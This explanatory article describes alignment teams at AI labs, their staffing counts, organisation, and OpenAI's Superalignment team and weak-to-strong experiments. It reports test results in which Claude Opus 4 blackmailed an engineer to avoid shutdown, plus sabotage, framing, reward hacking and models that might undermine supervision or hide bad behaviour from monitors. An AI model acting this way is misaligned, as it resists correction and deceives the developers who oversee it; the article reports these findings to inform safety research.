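# Alignment research teams at AI labs: staffing, growth and delegation to AI

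## What an alignment team does and what it needs

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of this work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). A dedicated alignment team is a group at such a lab whose main task is alignment research. It is part of a larger safety staff that also handles misuse, risk testing, content policy and security.

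Labs need alignment teams because of how they build models. A model first learns to predict a huge body of text. It then goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves, including whether it follows instructions, what it refuses, and how it acts when it has tools and a goal. Developers train this behaviour by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than programming it line by line, so the model can learn something other than what they intended. For instance, it may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

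### Alignment and its neighbours

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, the user asks the model for help with something harmful, while in misalignment the model itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, a misaligned model might confidently give answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. The paper defines "knowingly" broadly, so that it covers biases instilled by training as well as deliberate deception. It does not cover honest mistakes, such as an AI running a power grid overloading a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

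Nearly everyone on a lab's safety staff deals with hacking in some way, so it shows how their jobs differ. Misuse prevention staff build monitors that spot users planning cybercrimes. Dangerous-capability testers give the model a set of break-in tasks and record how many it completes. Content policy staff might decide how much a chatbot should tell a student who asks how a computer virus spreads. Security engineers limit how many people can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without anyone else's approval. When a model breaks into a system nobody asked it to touch, alignment researchers have to find out why it did so and how to train it not to.

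Labs don't divide the work this neatly. OpenAI's job advertisements describe a misalignment group within its Safety Systems department (*Researcher, Misalignment Research*) and a separate Alignment team (*Researcher, Alignment*). Anthropic's advertisement for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* includes defences against adversarial attacks, which would count as misuse prevention elsewhere, and research into whether models have moral status. Any count of alignment researchers therefore depends a good deal on which work is counted as alignment.

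### From a hypothesis to a released model

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one Anthropic project from beginning to end. The project started with a test in which Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to stop a fictional company from carrying out its plan to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

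The researchers had two main explanations. Post-training might have been accidentally rewarding this sort of behaviour, in which case the rewards would need fixing. Or the model might have picked it up from its pretraining text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AIs, and post-training was failing to correct it. In that case, the team would need to add the missing training. To find out, the team ran a scaled-down version of post-training, focused on the alignment data, on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off early, which fits the second explanation much better than the first. The second explanation also fitted the training data, since almost all of Anthropic's alignment training at the time consisted of chat conversations, whereas the blackmail test had the model acting through software tools.

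The team first tried the obvious fix, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. The team then tried data less like the tests, writing conversations in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These worked as well as the largest of the earlier datasets, with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

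The advice data also looks very little like the tests, so a good score after training on it is harder to dismiss as the result of teaching to the test. Anthropic had already seen the limits of that approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on close imitations of the test scenarios. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

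The last step was to add the new data to a full-scale training run and watch for side effects. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on the imitation scenarios, so its score is weaker evidence than its successors' scores. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests cannot rule out situations in which even the later models would choose to do something catastrophic.

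In a project like this, a research scientist usually forms the hypotheses and designs the experiment that can tell them apart. A research engineer builds the training and testing code, makes it fast, and looks for faults, which in machine learning often show up only as a disappointing score. The division is loose, and Anthropic advertises the two jobs as one, for people who could call themselves both. A manager assigns people to the promising projects and takes the results to whoever controls the main training run. OpenAI also hires a *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, who writes project plans, tracks the work and takes on priorities that have no other owner.

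Plenty of research never reaches a released model. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that four things decide whether the people in charge of a model will adopt a safety technique:

- whether it solves a problem they care about
- what it does to the model's performance
- what it adds to the cost of running the model
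- how hard it is to build into the existing code

Academic papers often neglect the second. A monitor for cybercrime is useless in a product if it keeps flagging ordinary users, and many papers never check for this. Techniques that seem to add almost no overhead on paper can fail the fourth. A filter that reads only the model's text output is fairly easy to add, but even a small change to the model's internal calculations means altering finely tuned code that many other teams depend on and have good reason to protect.

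### The main kinds of work

The blackmail project was mostly alignment in post-training, which means changing the training to produce better behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions several current efforts of this kind, including better reward models (the systems that score a model's outputs during training) and training models to be honest about what they have done. Nanda says the standard fix for any given fault is to add training examples of the right behaviour. This often works, though Nanda expects it to fail against deception. Similarly, Shah and colleagues warn that a lab that uses its monitor as a training signal may teach the model to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

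Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge AI work that is too hard for them to check unaided. A reviewer who cannot follow a long program cannot know to reward a correct version over a subtly broken one, and this problem gets worse as models improve. The usual approach is to have AI help check the work. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Some oversight tools are already in use. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* mentions two for the company's coding agent Codex, code review and action monitoring.

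Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to learn what drives its behaviour. In a well-known demonstration, researchers adjusted the internal activity of a version of Claude so that it constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers hope to find and read the internal signs of something like deception. Nanda makes a modest case for the field in another 80,000 Hours interview, arguing that people are probably safer around a dangerous technology when they know how it works.

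Alignment evaluations test what a model does when it has the chance to misbehave, while capability tests measure what it can do. One example of an alignment evaluation is the blackmail scenario, a type of staged temptation that researchers call a honeypot. Researchers also test their own methods by training a model to have a flaw or to defeat a safety technique, then checking whether the technique still works.

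### What a team needs besides people

Most discussions of what an alignment team needs start with compute, the processing power it may use for training and experiments. The blackmail project used small and mid-sized models for most of its experiments, but the final step had to be part of a full-scale run, which no alignment team can arrange by itself. Safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. That estimate covers operating a safeguard and doesn't measure the research budget. A team's priority in the queue can matter as much as the size of its allocation. When OpenAI paused many research jobs that summer until it could move them to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

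Access to unreleased models is the main thing a lab can offer that a university cannot. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and Anthropic found problems including a tendency to blackmail. Insiders also know which internal tests the product teams care about, and some of those tests are not public. Nanda therefore advises outside researchers to produce evidence good enough that a lab's safety team will spend its own time finishing the work.

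An alignment team also needs engineering support. A large technology company has excellent tools, but did not design them for a small group with unusual requirements. Google DeepMind's safety team set up a small engineering group dedicated to speeding up the rest of the team's research, and Nanda rates its effect very highly.

An alignment team normally has only a right to advise on releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the labs' published safety rules, quotes OpenAI's rules, under which the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and which remaining risks to accept. An internal safety advisory group advises that person before the decision. The same person is responsible for providing resources for the safeguards.

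Advice can still influence a lab's decisions. Nanda says a few senior researchers at Google DeepMind earn influence by being reliable, which includes saying so when a supposed danger is only scaremongering. The rest of the team gives them evidence and working code. Written thresholds also help, because they force the lab to discuss safety early. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for hacking ability, which according to Nanda created real interest in safeguards before anyone urgently needed them. In August 2026 OpenAI went further and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

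### Three ways to organise the work

A lab can put its alignment researchers in a separate team with its own leader and agenda, which protects slow work from launch dates. Nanda observes that a fix rushed out because a fault is blocking a launch tends to be shallower than one that researchers prepared in advance. A team outside the release schedule has more time to prepare. The drawback is that the team is more distant from the rest of the lab. When OpenAI moved the researchers of one such team into its wider research arm in 2024, several safety experts told The Information that separating them might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A separate team may also find that nobody wants to add its methods to the main code.

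Alternatively, the lab can embed researchers in the groups that develop the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives arguments for and against this. The article concerns risk assessment, and OpenAI denies having disbanded the team, but the arguments also apply to alignment. Embedding places the analysis next to the engineering and avoids a central office where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. However, no single team has an overview, and outsiders have no named group to hold responsible for a bad decision. Embedded researchers also work alongside colleagues whose main concern is the next release, so work on long-term problems can easily fall behind.

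In the third arrangement, the safety teams stay intact but report to the same leader as research. OpenAI adopted it in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. An earlier role is a real advantage because a flaw is much easier to fix during training than in launch week. Critics answer that such a team has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. One leader can settle a conflict between speed and safety privately, while two would have to argue it before the chief executive.

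The evidence for any of these claims is thin, consisting of some unnamed experts, a memo from an executive with a stake in the matter, and the experience of a few insiders. The reporting line probably also matters less than the debate over it implies. Under OpenAI's rules, the leadership makes the release decision no matter who the team reports to, so independence only gives a separate team a better chance of being heard and makes it more likely that people will notice when the leadership overrules it.

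Labs have also looked to AI to make up for the shortage of researchers. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) named training AI systems to do alignment research as one of its three pillars. By 2026, OpenAI considered automated alignment research urgent enough to prioritize it over improving its models' mathematical ability.

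## How many alignment researchers the labs employ

Published figures for OpenAI's safety workforce range from about 15 people to about 200. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of safety work. The low figure is an outsider's estimate of full-time technical safety researchers, while the high one covers a much wider group of staff, including the people who write the rules for how models should behave. Labs seldom publish their own counts, so comparing them means relying on staff profiles, research papers and job advertisements, each of which misses different people.

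### What the labs disclose

The most direct attempt to count the labs' alignment researchers was a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked companies to list their technical safety research teams and the number of full-time equivalents on each. (Two half-time researchers make one full-time equivalent, or FTE.) It told them to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Full answers would have settled most of the questions in this section.

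Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount. It reported "10+" people on a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking the model into ignoring its rules. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two. Google DeepMind answered other parts of the survey, but the published answers include none from it to this question.

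Even a list of teams goes out of date quickly. OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as the leaders of its safety research. The Next Web reported that by July Heidecke was leaving and Glaese had a bigger job.

A better number for OpenAI came out in court. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, said during the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an item in The Verge's live coverage. Kolter described several groups:

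- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which applies OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities
- alignment, which helps train the models
- model policy, which writes the specification of how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

Only one of these is a dedicated alignment team, and the coverage gives no separate figure for it. A lab knows who works there, but it also chooses which teams to include, and a broad count usually makes it look better. This was true for OpenAI in court, where Kolter also had to discuss the safety teams it had dissolved.

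### Estimates from outside

The most detailed public estimate is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, found by searching the web, partly with Google's Gemini Deep Research tool. It estimates each organisation's FTEs from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and describes the final figures as intuitive guesses. Of the 70 organisations, 67 were still active in 2025, with about 600 FTEs between them. Another 500 or so FTEs worked on non-technical subjects such as policy and advocacy.

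The analysis gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Together the four labs have 90, or about 15% of the field. The largest employer on the list is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50.

One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. The author replied that they covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, judged partly from the labs' research agendas and publications, and that they might be too low because both labs had grown quickly. The author added that the figures leave out people who work on safety some of the time, and that a large lab may have many of them. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40.

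The analysis lists 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a researcher there estimated the true number at 18. This is only one entry, but it suggests how large the errors can be. Counting from a website is also harder for a lab with thousands of employees than for a university group.

The growth rate needs even more care. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and finds that the number of technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. It counts each organisation at its current size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers as early as 2010, and Anthropic with 40 from 2021. The curve therefore reflects the founding and closing of organisations but not hiring within them. The method also inflates the figures for the early years, as the author acknowledged, which makes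 growth look slower than it was.

So the 21% doesn't measure how fast the labs' alignment teams have grown. One reader compared it with the growth of capabilities research, which the reader estimated at 30% to 40% a year, based partly on OpenAI's rise from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. The comparison is unfair to safety research because the capabilities estimate consists largely of growth within organisations, which the 21% leaves out.

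The author's earlier estimate of about 300 FTEs in the technical field in 2022 gives a rough alternative growth rate of about 26% a year, a doubling in three years. That rate may instead be too high, because the 2022 list missed organisations that already existed. A reader who noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising calculated that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. The author attributed the revisions to the longer list and the change of model.

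In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much higher count for the labs. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" and called the underlying figures a rough estimate. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. According to Mentat, the column does not define a safety role or explain how Olson counted.

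The growth analysis counts 85 people at three of those labs and does not list xAI. Olson's total is more than four times as high and came about six months later. Hiring could explain some of the difference, but a fourfold rise in half a year is implausible. Olson probably included many people who work on misuse prevention, testing or policy, whom the growth analysis leaves out. The 3.4% is useful as a rough figure for safety staff in general, but not for the share who do alignment research.

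Research papers are another source of evidence. The Future of Life Institute counted each company's publications on technical safety from 2023 to May 2026. It extended a collection that Zach Stein-Perlman built for AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors the labs. The collection includes work on misuse as well as misalignment, but excludes the safety reports that accompany new models.

| Company | Team size given in the 2026 survey | Outside estimate of technical safety FTEs, 2025 | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
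|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Teams named, no number | 40 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | 30 | 40 |
| OpenAI | Teams named, no number | 15 | 28 |
| Meta | Teams named, no number | 5 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Survey not returned | Not listed | 4 |
| Z.ai | 10+, on product safety | Not listed | 0 |
| xAI | Survey not returned | Not listed | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Survey not returned | Not listed | 0 |
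| Mistral | Survey not returned | Not listed | 0 |

The top four labs rank in the same order by estimated headcount and by paper count. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the growth analysis used publications to estimate the headcounts.

Counting authors instead of papers would also give an inaccurate number of employees, because some authors don't work for the lab. Anthropic's fellowship, for example, funds outside researchers for four months and has Anthropic staff mentor them. Other people do alignment work at a lab but never appear on a paper, because they build monitors or change the training of a product. Z.ai has at least ten technical safety staff but no papers in the collection. A lab can also decide to publish less without employing fewer people, so OpenAI's count of two papers in 2023, 12 in 2024 and nine in 2025 doesn't show how its staffing changed.

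### What job postings add

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the labs' careers pages in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share of sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

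Alignment can be only part of the research share, and the study does not report it separately. The number of jobs may also be small. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 open roles in total and roughly 50 across all research.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that job postings describe the people a company wants to hire, not those it has. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One posting may lead to ten hires or none. Research's share of postings can also fall while research hiring rises, if sales hiring rises faster. The study is good evidence that both companies were expanding their sales operations quickly, but weak evidence about whether their alignment teams were growing.

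The newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to sort job openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by function. Anthropic had the most openings in safety. OpenAI had an alignment team but publicly advertised no jobs on it, and had only seven research openings across ten named research teams.

The newsletter offers three explanations for OpenAI's short list: the teams were full, the company was hiring privately, or it had turned from research to products. The author favours the last, citing 31 openings for product engineers, but concedes that postings leave out private hires and internal transfers, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The alignment research community is small and many of its members already know one another, so private hiring seems at least as likely as a turn to products.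 OpenAI has publicly advertised alignment jobs at other times.

The two studies' results also differ widely. The newsletter found 708 openings at three labs combined, while Denain and Hutcheson's figures imply about that many at OpenAI alone. The newsletter put sales at around 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above Epoch AI's figures. The studies collected their data at different times and used different categories, but the differences are still a reason to distrust precise trends drawn from careers pages.

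### How the definition changes the share

Calculating the share of employees who work on alignment also requires a lab's total headcount, which is uncertain too. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025) for The Information, put the company at more than 3,000 employees in November 2025. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report from four months later that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of 2026. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter.

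*Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, an essay from when the company was much smaller, estimated that it had roughly 100 people in capabilities research, 30 in alignment research and 15 in policy research. These figures give alignment's share of the research staff rather than of the whole company.

| Who counts as working on alignment or safety at OpenAI | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
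| Full-time technical safety researchers (outside estimate, 2025) | 15 | 4,500 employees | 0.3% |
| All safety staff (Kolter, 2026) | 200 | 4,500 employees | 4.4% |
| The same 200 people after the planned expansion | 200 | 8,000 employees | 2.5% |
| Alignment researchers (older estimate) | 30 | 145 researchers | 21% |

The first row combines a 2025 estimate with a 2026 total, so it is only a rough guide. Still, a critic could cite it to show that OpenAI neglects alignment, and a defender could cite the second row, which is 13 times as high, without either of them inventing anything. The last row looks far better than the others mainly because it leaves out everyone who doesn't do research.

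*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that the company's staff focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The later outside estimate of 15 is close to that figure, so it may be a fair count of this small group in 2024, though it would miss anyone OpenAI hired or reassigned afterwards.

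The third row shows the safety share if OpenAI expanded to 8,000 employees without adding safety staff. To keep the share at 4.4%, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff, 156 more than Kolter's figure. The Financial Times reported that most of the new employees would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the new researchers and engineers could work on alignment, so the share won't necessarily fall.

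Total research staff is a better baseline than total headcount for judging whether alignment keeps pace with capabilities, because hiring salespeople does not make a model harder to align. But outsiders don't know how many researchers the labs employ. Reports of OpenAI's growth give the size of the whole company, but not how many of the 4,500 employees were researchers.

A headcount also leaves out compute, such as the 20% of its secured supply that OpenAI pledged to one alignment effort in 2023.

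### Labs with little or no documented alignment staff

The evidence is thinnest for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there and no continuing work on existential safety, meaning preventing catastrophes that could threaten humanity. xAI did not return the institute's survey, and the institute found no technical safety papers from xAI. Mentat mentions reports of a safety team of two or three people. xAI has published a risk management framework, but that doesn't show that anyone there is doing alignment research.

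Meta has an alignment team. In the survey, it named a group that combines preparedness, adversarial testing and alignment, and its safety framework refers to a Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta has not disclosed the group's size. The outside estimate of five people may be well out of date, because it dates from 2025, the year Meta's superintelligence safety effort began, according to the growth analysis.

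Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is not graded by the institute, listed in the growth analysis or included in Olson's total, which covers four other companies. There is no usable figure for its alignment staff. They would be hard to count because the company's stated purpose is to build a safe superintelligence, so it could reasonably describe nearly all of its technical staff as working on safety.

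Z.ai is the only Chinese developer with a staffing figure, "10+", and that figure covers product safety. Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between its Qwen model team and the company's security team, and has not published a headcount for either. The institute found four technical safety papers from Alibaba. It found no papers from DeepSeek, no published safety framework and no plan for monitoring models used inside the company. DeepSeek did not return the survey. Mistral, the French developer, has a similarly empty record.

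Gaps in the sources may account for some of this. A critic of the growth analysis pointed out that it omits many Chinese research groups, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. The institute searched specifically for papers from Chinese companies, so its findings are better evidence than a company's absence from the growth analysis. But publications and voluntary survey answers can't rule out that DeepSeek has alignment researchers it hasn't publicly disclosed.

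## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out, within four years, how people can control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured up to that point, but people familiar with the team's work said it never received that share. About ten months after the announcement, both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

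### The plan

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever set out a plan that starts from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the main method for training chatbots. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely, so the method fails when the work is too hard for people to judge. They thought that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, could arrive within the decade, and wrote that OpenAI had no way of steering one.

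The team planned first to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that system's work and align more capable systems step by step, rather than trying to align a superintelligence directly. The idea had been one of the three pillars of OpenAI's 2022 alignment agenda, and it now became the goal of a whole team.

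Everything then depends on whether people can trust the first automated researcher. The plan had three steps for this:

1. **Develop a training method that works on tasks people can't judge.** The team would work on scalable oversight and on generalisation, here meaning how a model trained on tasks that people can supervise behaves on tasks they can't.
2. **Validate the trained model.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
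3. **Stress-test the whole process.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its tools caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

Without the deliberately misaligned models, it would be hard to interpret a result where the validation tools found no problems, because the tools might have missed them. But researchers can only plant the kinds of flaws they have thought of.

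Leike and Sutskever said the team would succeed only if its evidence and arguments convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. They also noted that the usual assumptions might fail, for example if a model learned to detect and undermine its supervision during training. If the team could not reach high confidence in its solutions, they hoped its findings would at least help others plan.

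The members came from OpenAI's existing alignment team and from other parts of the company. Leike said that most of the old alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI also advertised for machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. After the two leaders resigned, about 25 people remained, Kahn reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, an initial member, later compared the team's ambition to Operation Warp Speed, the urgent US programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

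In December 2023 OpenAI also announced a $10 million grant programme through which the team would support academics, nonprofits and students working on the alignment of superhuman systems.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team's best-known experiment tested what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. Nobody could try this with a person and a superintelligence, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small AI model in place of the person (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). The small model labelled examples, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes.

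There is good reason to expect this to fail, because training rewards the larger model for matching the labels, so it might learn to reproduce the errors in them. But it could work because the larger model has already learned a great deal from pretraining and may already be able to do the task well. In that case, the labels only have to show it which task to do.

The researchers compared three scores on each task. They trained the small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy, which is the weak teacher's score. They then trained the large model on the small model's labels to get the student's score. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do. Their main measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), combines the three:

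PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher's score)

For example, suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A PGR of zero means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels. The same student score would give a lower PGR if the ceiling were higher. With a ceiling of 95%, the PGR would be 15 ÷ 35, or about 0.43.

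Burns and colleagues used models built like GPT-4, with the same general design and training text, but in many sizes. The largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into two-way choices | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
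| Chess puzzles, predicting the best first move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the human preferences |

Surprisingly, students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. The most impressive improvement came on the language benchmarks, where the researchers added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of its teacher's mistakes, but with smaller students the added term made results slightly worse.

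The paper's chess experiment comes closest to testing the team's larger strategy, in which each generation of aligned models helps align the next. The researchers used a tiny model's labels to train a slightly larger model, whose labels were then used to train a larger one still, and so on. This worked better than training a huge model directly on the tiny model's labels, especially for the largest students. But the same method gave only small gains on the language benchmarks in early trials and none on reward modelling.

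Reward modelling is the task that matters most for alignment, and it had the worst results. RLHF trains a chatbot to score well with its reward model, so if weak supervision produces a poor reward model, the chatbot will be trained poorly too. The extra training on conversations improved PGR by about 10% to 20%. Burns and colleagues got it up to 30% or 40% only by also stopping the training at the best moment, which they found by checking against correct answers that nobody would have in the situation they were trying to imitate. They concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

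The team also didn't test what happens when a chatbot is trained against one of these reward models. A reward model could judge most ordinary answers correctly and still be open to reward hacking.

It is less clear how far the good results carry over to people supervising a superintelligence. Burns and colleagues named two differences that could make their experiment too easy. One is that a future model, having learned from so much human text, will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it could easily learn to give its human supervisor's answers, mistakes included. The large models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small models, and the larger students copied their teachers' errors less than the smaller ones did.

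The other difference is that the pretraining text already contained examples of people doing these tasks well. Superhuman abilities might not appear in any text, which could make them harder to draw out. To check this, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach newer image models that had not been trained on classification labels. The newer models still clearly outperformed AlexNet, which is encouraging, although recognising images is quite different from doing superhuman research.

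A third difference, which seems at least as important, is that the student in these experiments had no hidden aim of its own. A high PGR shows that weak labels can bring out an ability, but not whether a model trying to mislead its supervisor would behave as well. Leike and Sutskever had named that danger in the announcement and meant their stress tests to address it.

Later theory supports the cautious reading. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the method and traces them mainly to the quality of the weak teacher and to the training objective. A student that trains for too long will fit the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this when the gap between teacher and student was large. Accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had gone through the data once.

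The experiment was still an advance because it let researchers study by measurement a question they had mostly argued about in theory. Anyone with a small model and a larger one can repeat it. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

### The missing compute

OpenAI allocates compute through a budget that it reassesses every quarter. Researchers who need more between reviews can request extra, which the company calls "flex" compute. Six people familiar with Superalignment's work told Kahn that the team got far less than the promised 20% in the regular budget and that leadership routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

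OODA Loop reported a similar account from someone on the team, who said that leadership often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute and that this stopped the team from doing its work. The two reports may share sources, so they don't necessarily provide seven independent accounts.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and delivered the news. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board. According to the sources, Sutskever also stopped directing the team, which lost the only member with enough influence to get compute for it. Five said the shortage got worse after this. One said the team had been short of compute from the start.

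These accounts are compatible, since a shortage can get worse, but when it began affects who or what is to blame. A shortage that began in November would look like fallout from the failed attempt to remove the chief executive. If it began earlier, the pledge was already failing while the chief scientist was there to argue for it.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, and some may also have had a grievance. But Leike and Aschenbrenner made the same basic complaint under their own names. OpenAI later defended itself by arguing about what the pledge had covered, without giving figures for what the team had received. The team therefore very likely got much less than its members expected, though how much less is unknown.

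The team published the weak-to-strong experiment, which used GPT-4, despite the compute shortage. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back more ambitious ideas. That is plausible, since the plan depended on training and testing large models, but nobody outside the company can say what the team would have produced with more compute.

### The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One was Aschenbrenner, whom it described as an ally of Sutskever. The other was Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team before moving to work on reasoning. Both had co-written the weak-to-strong paper. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the matter, and it wasn't clear what either had leaked.

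Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and that staff did this all the time. He also said that OpenAI, when pressed to name the confidential part, pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

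Aschenbrenner argued that this was hardly secret, since the company had announced a four-year plan in July 2023. That plan would have ended in mid-2027, but its deadline was for solving alignment, and OpenAI could have considered the dates it used internally to plan for AGI more sensitive.

The interview also covered an earlier dispute over a memo in which Aschenbrenner argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or key research secrets. After a major security incident, Aschenbrenner sent the memo to some board members, which angered the leadership and led to a formal warning. By Aschenbrenner's account, when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, it said the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

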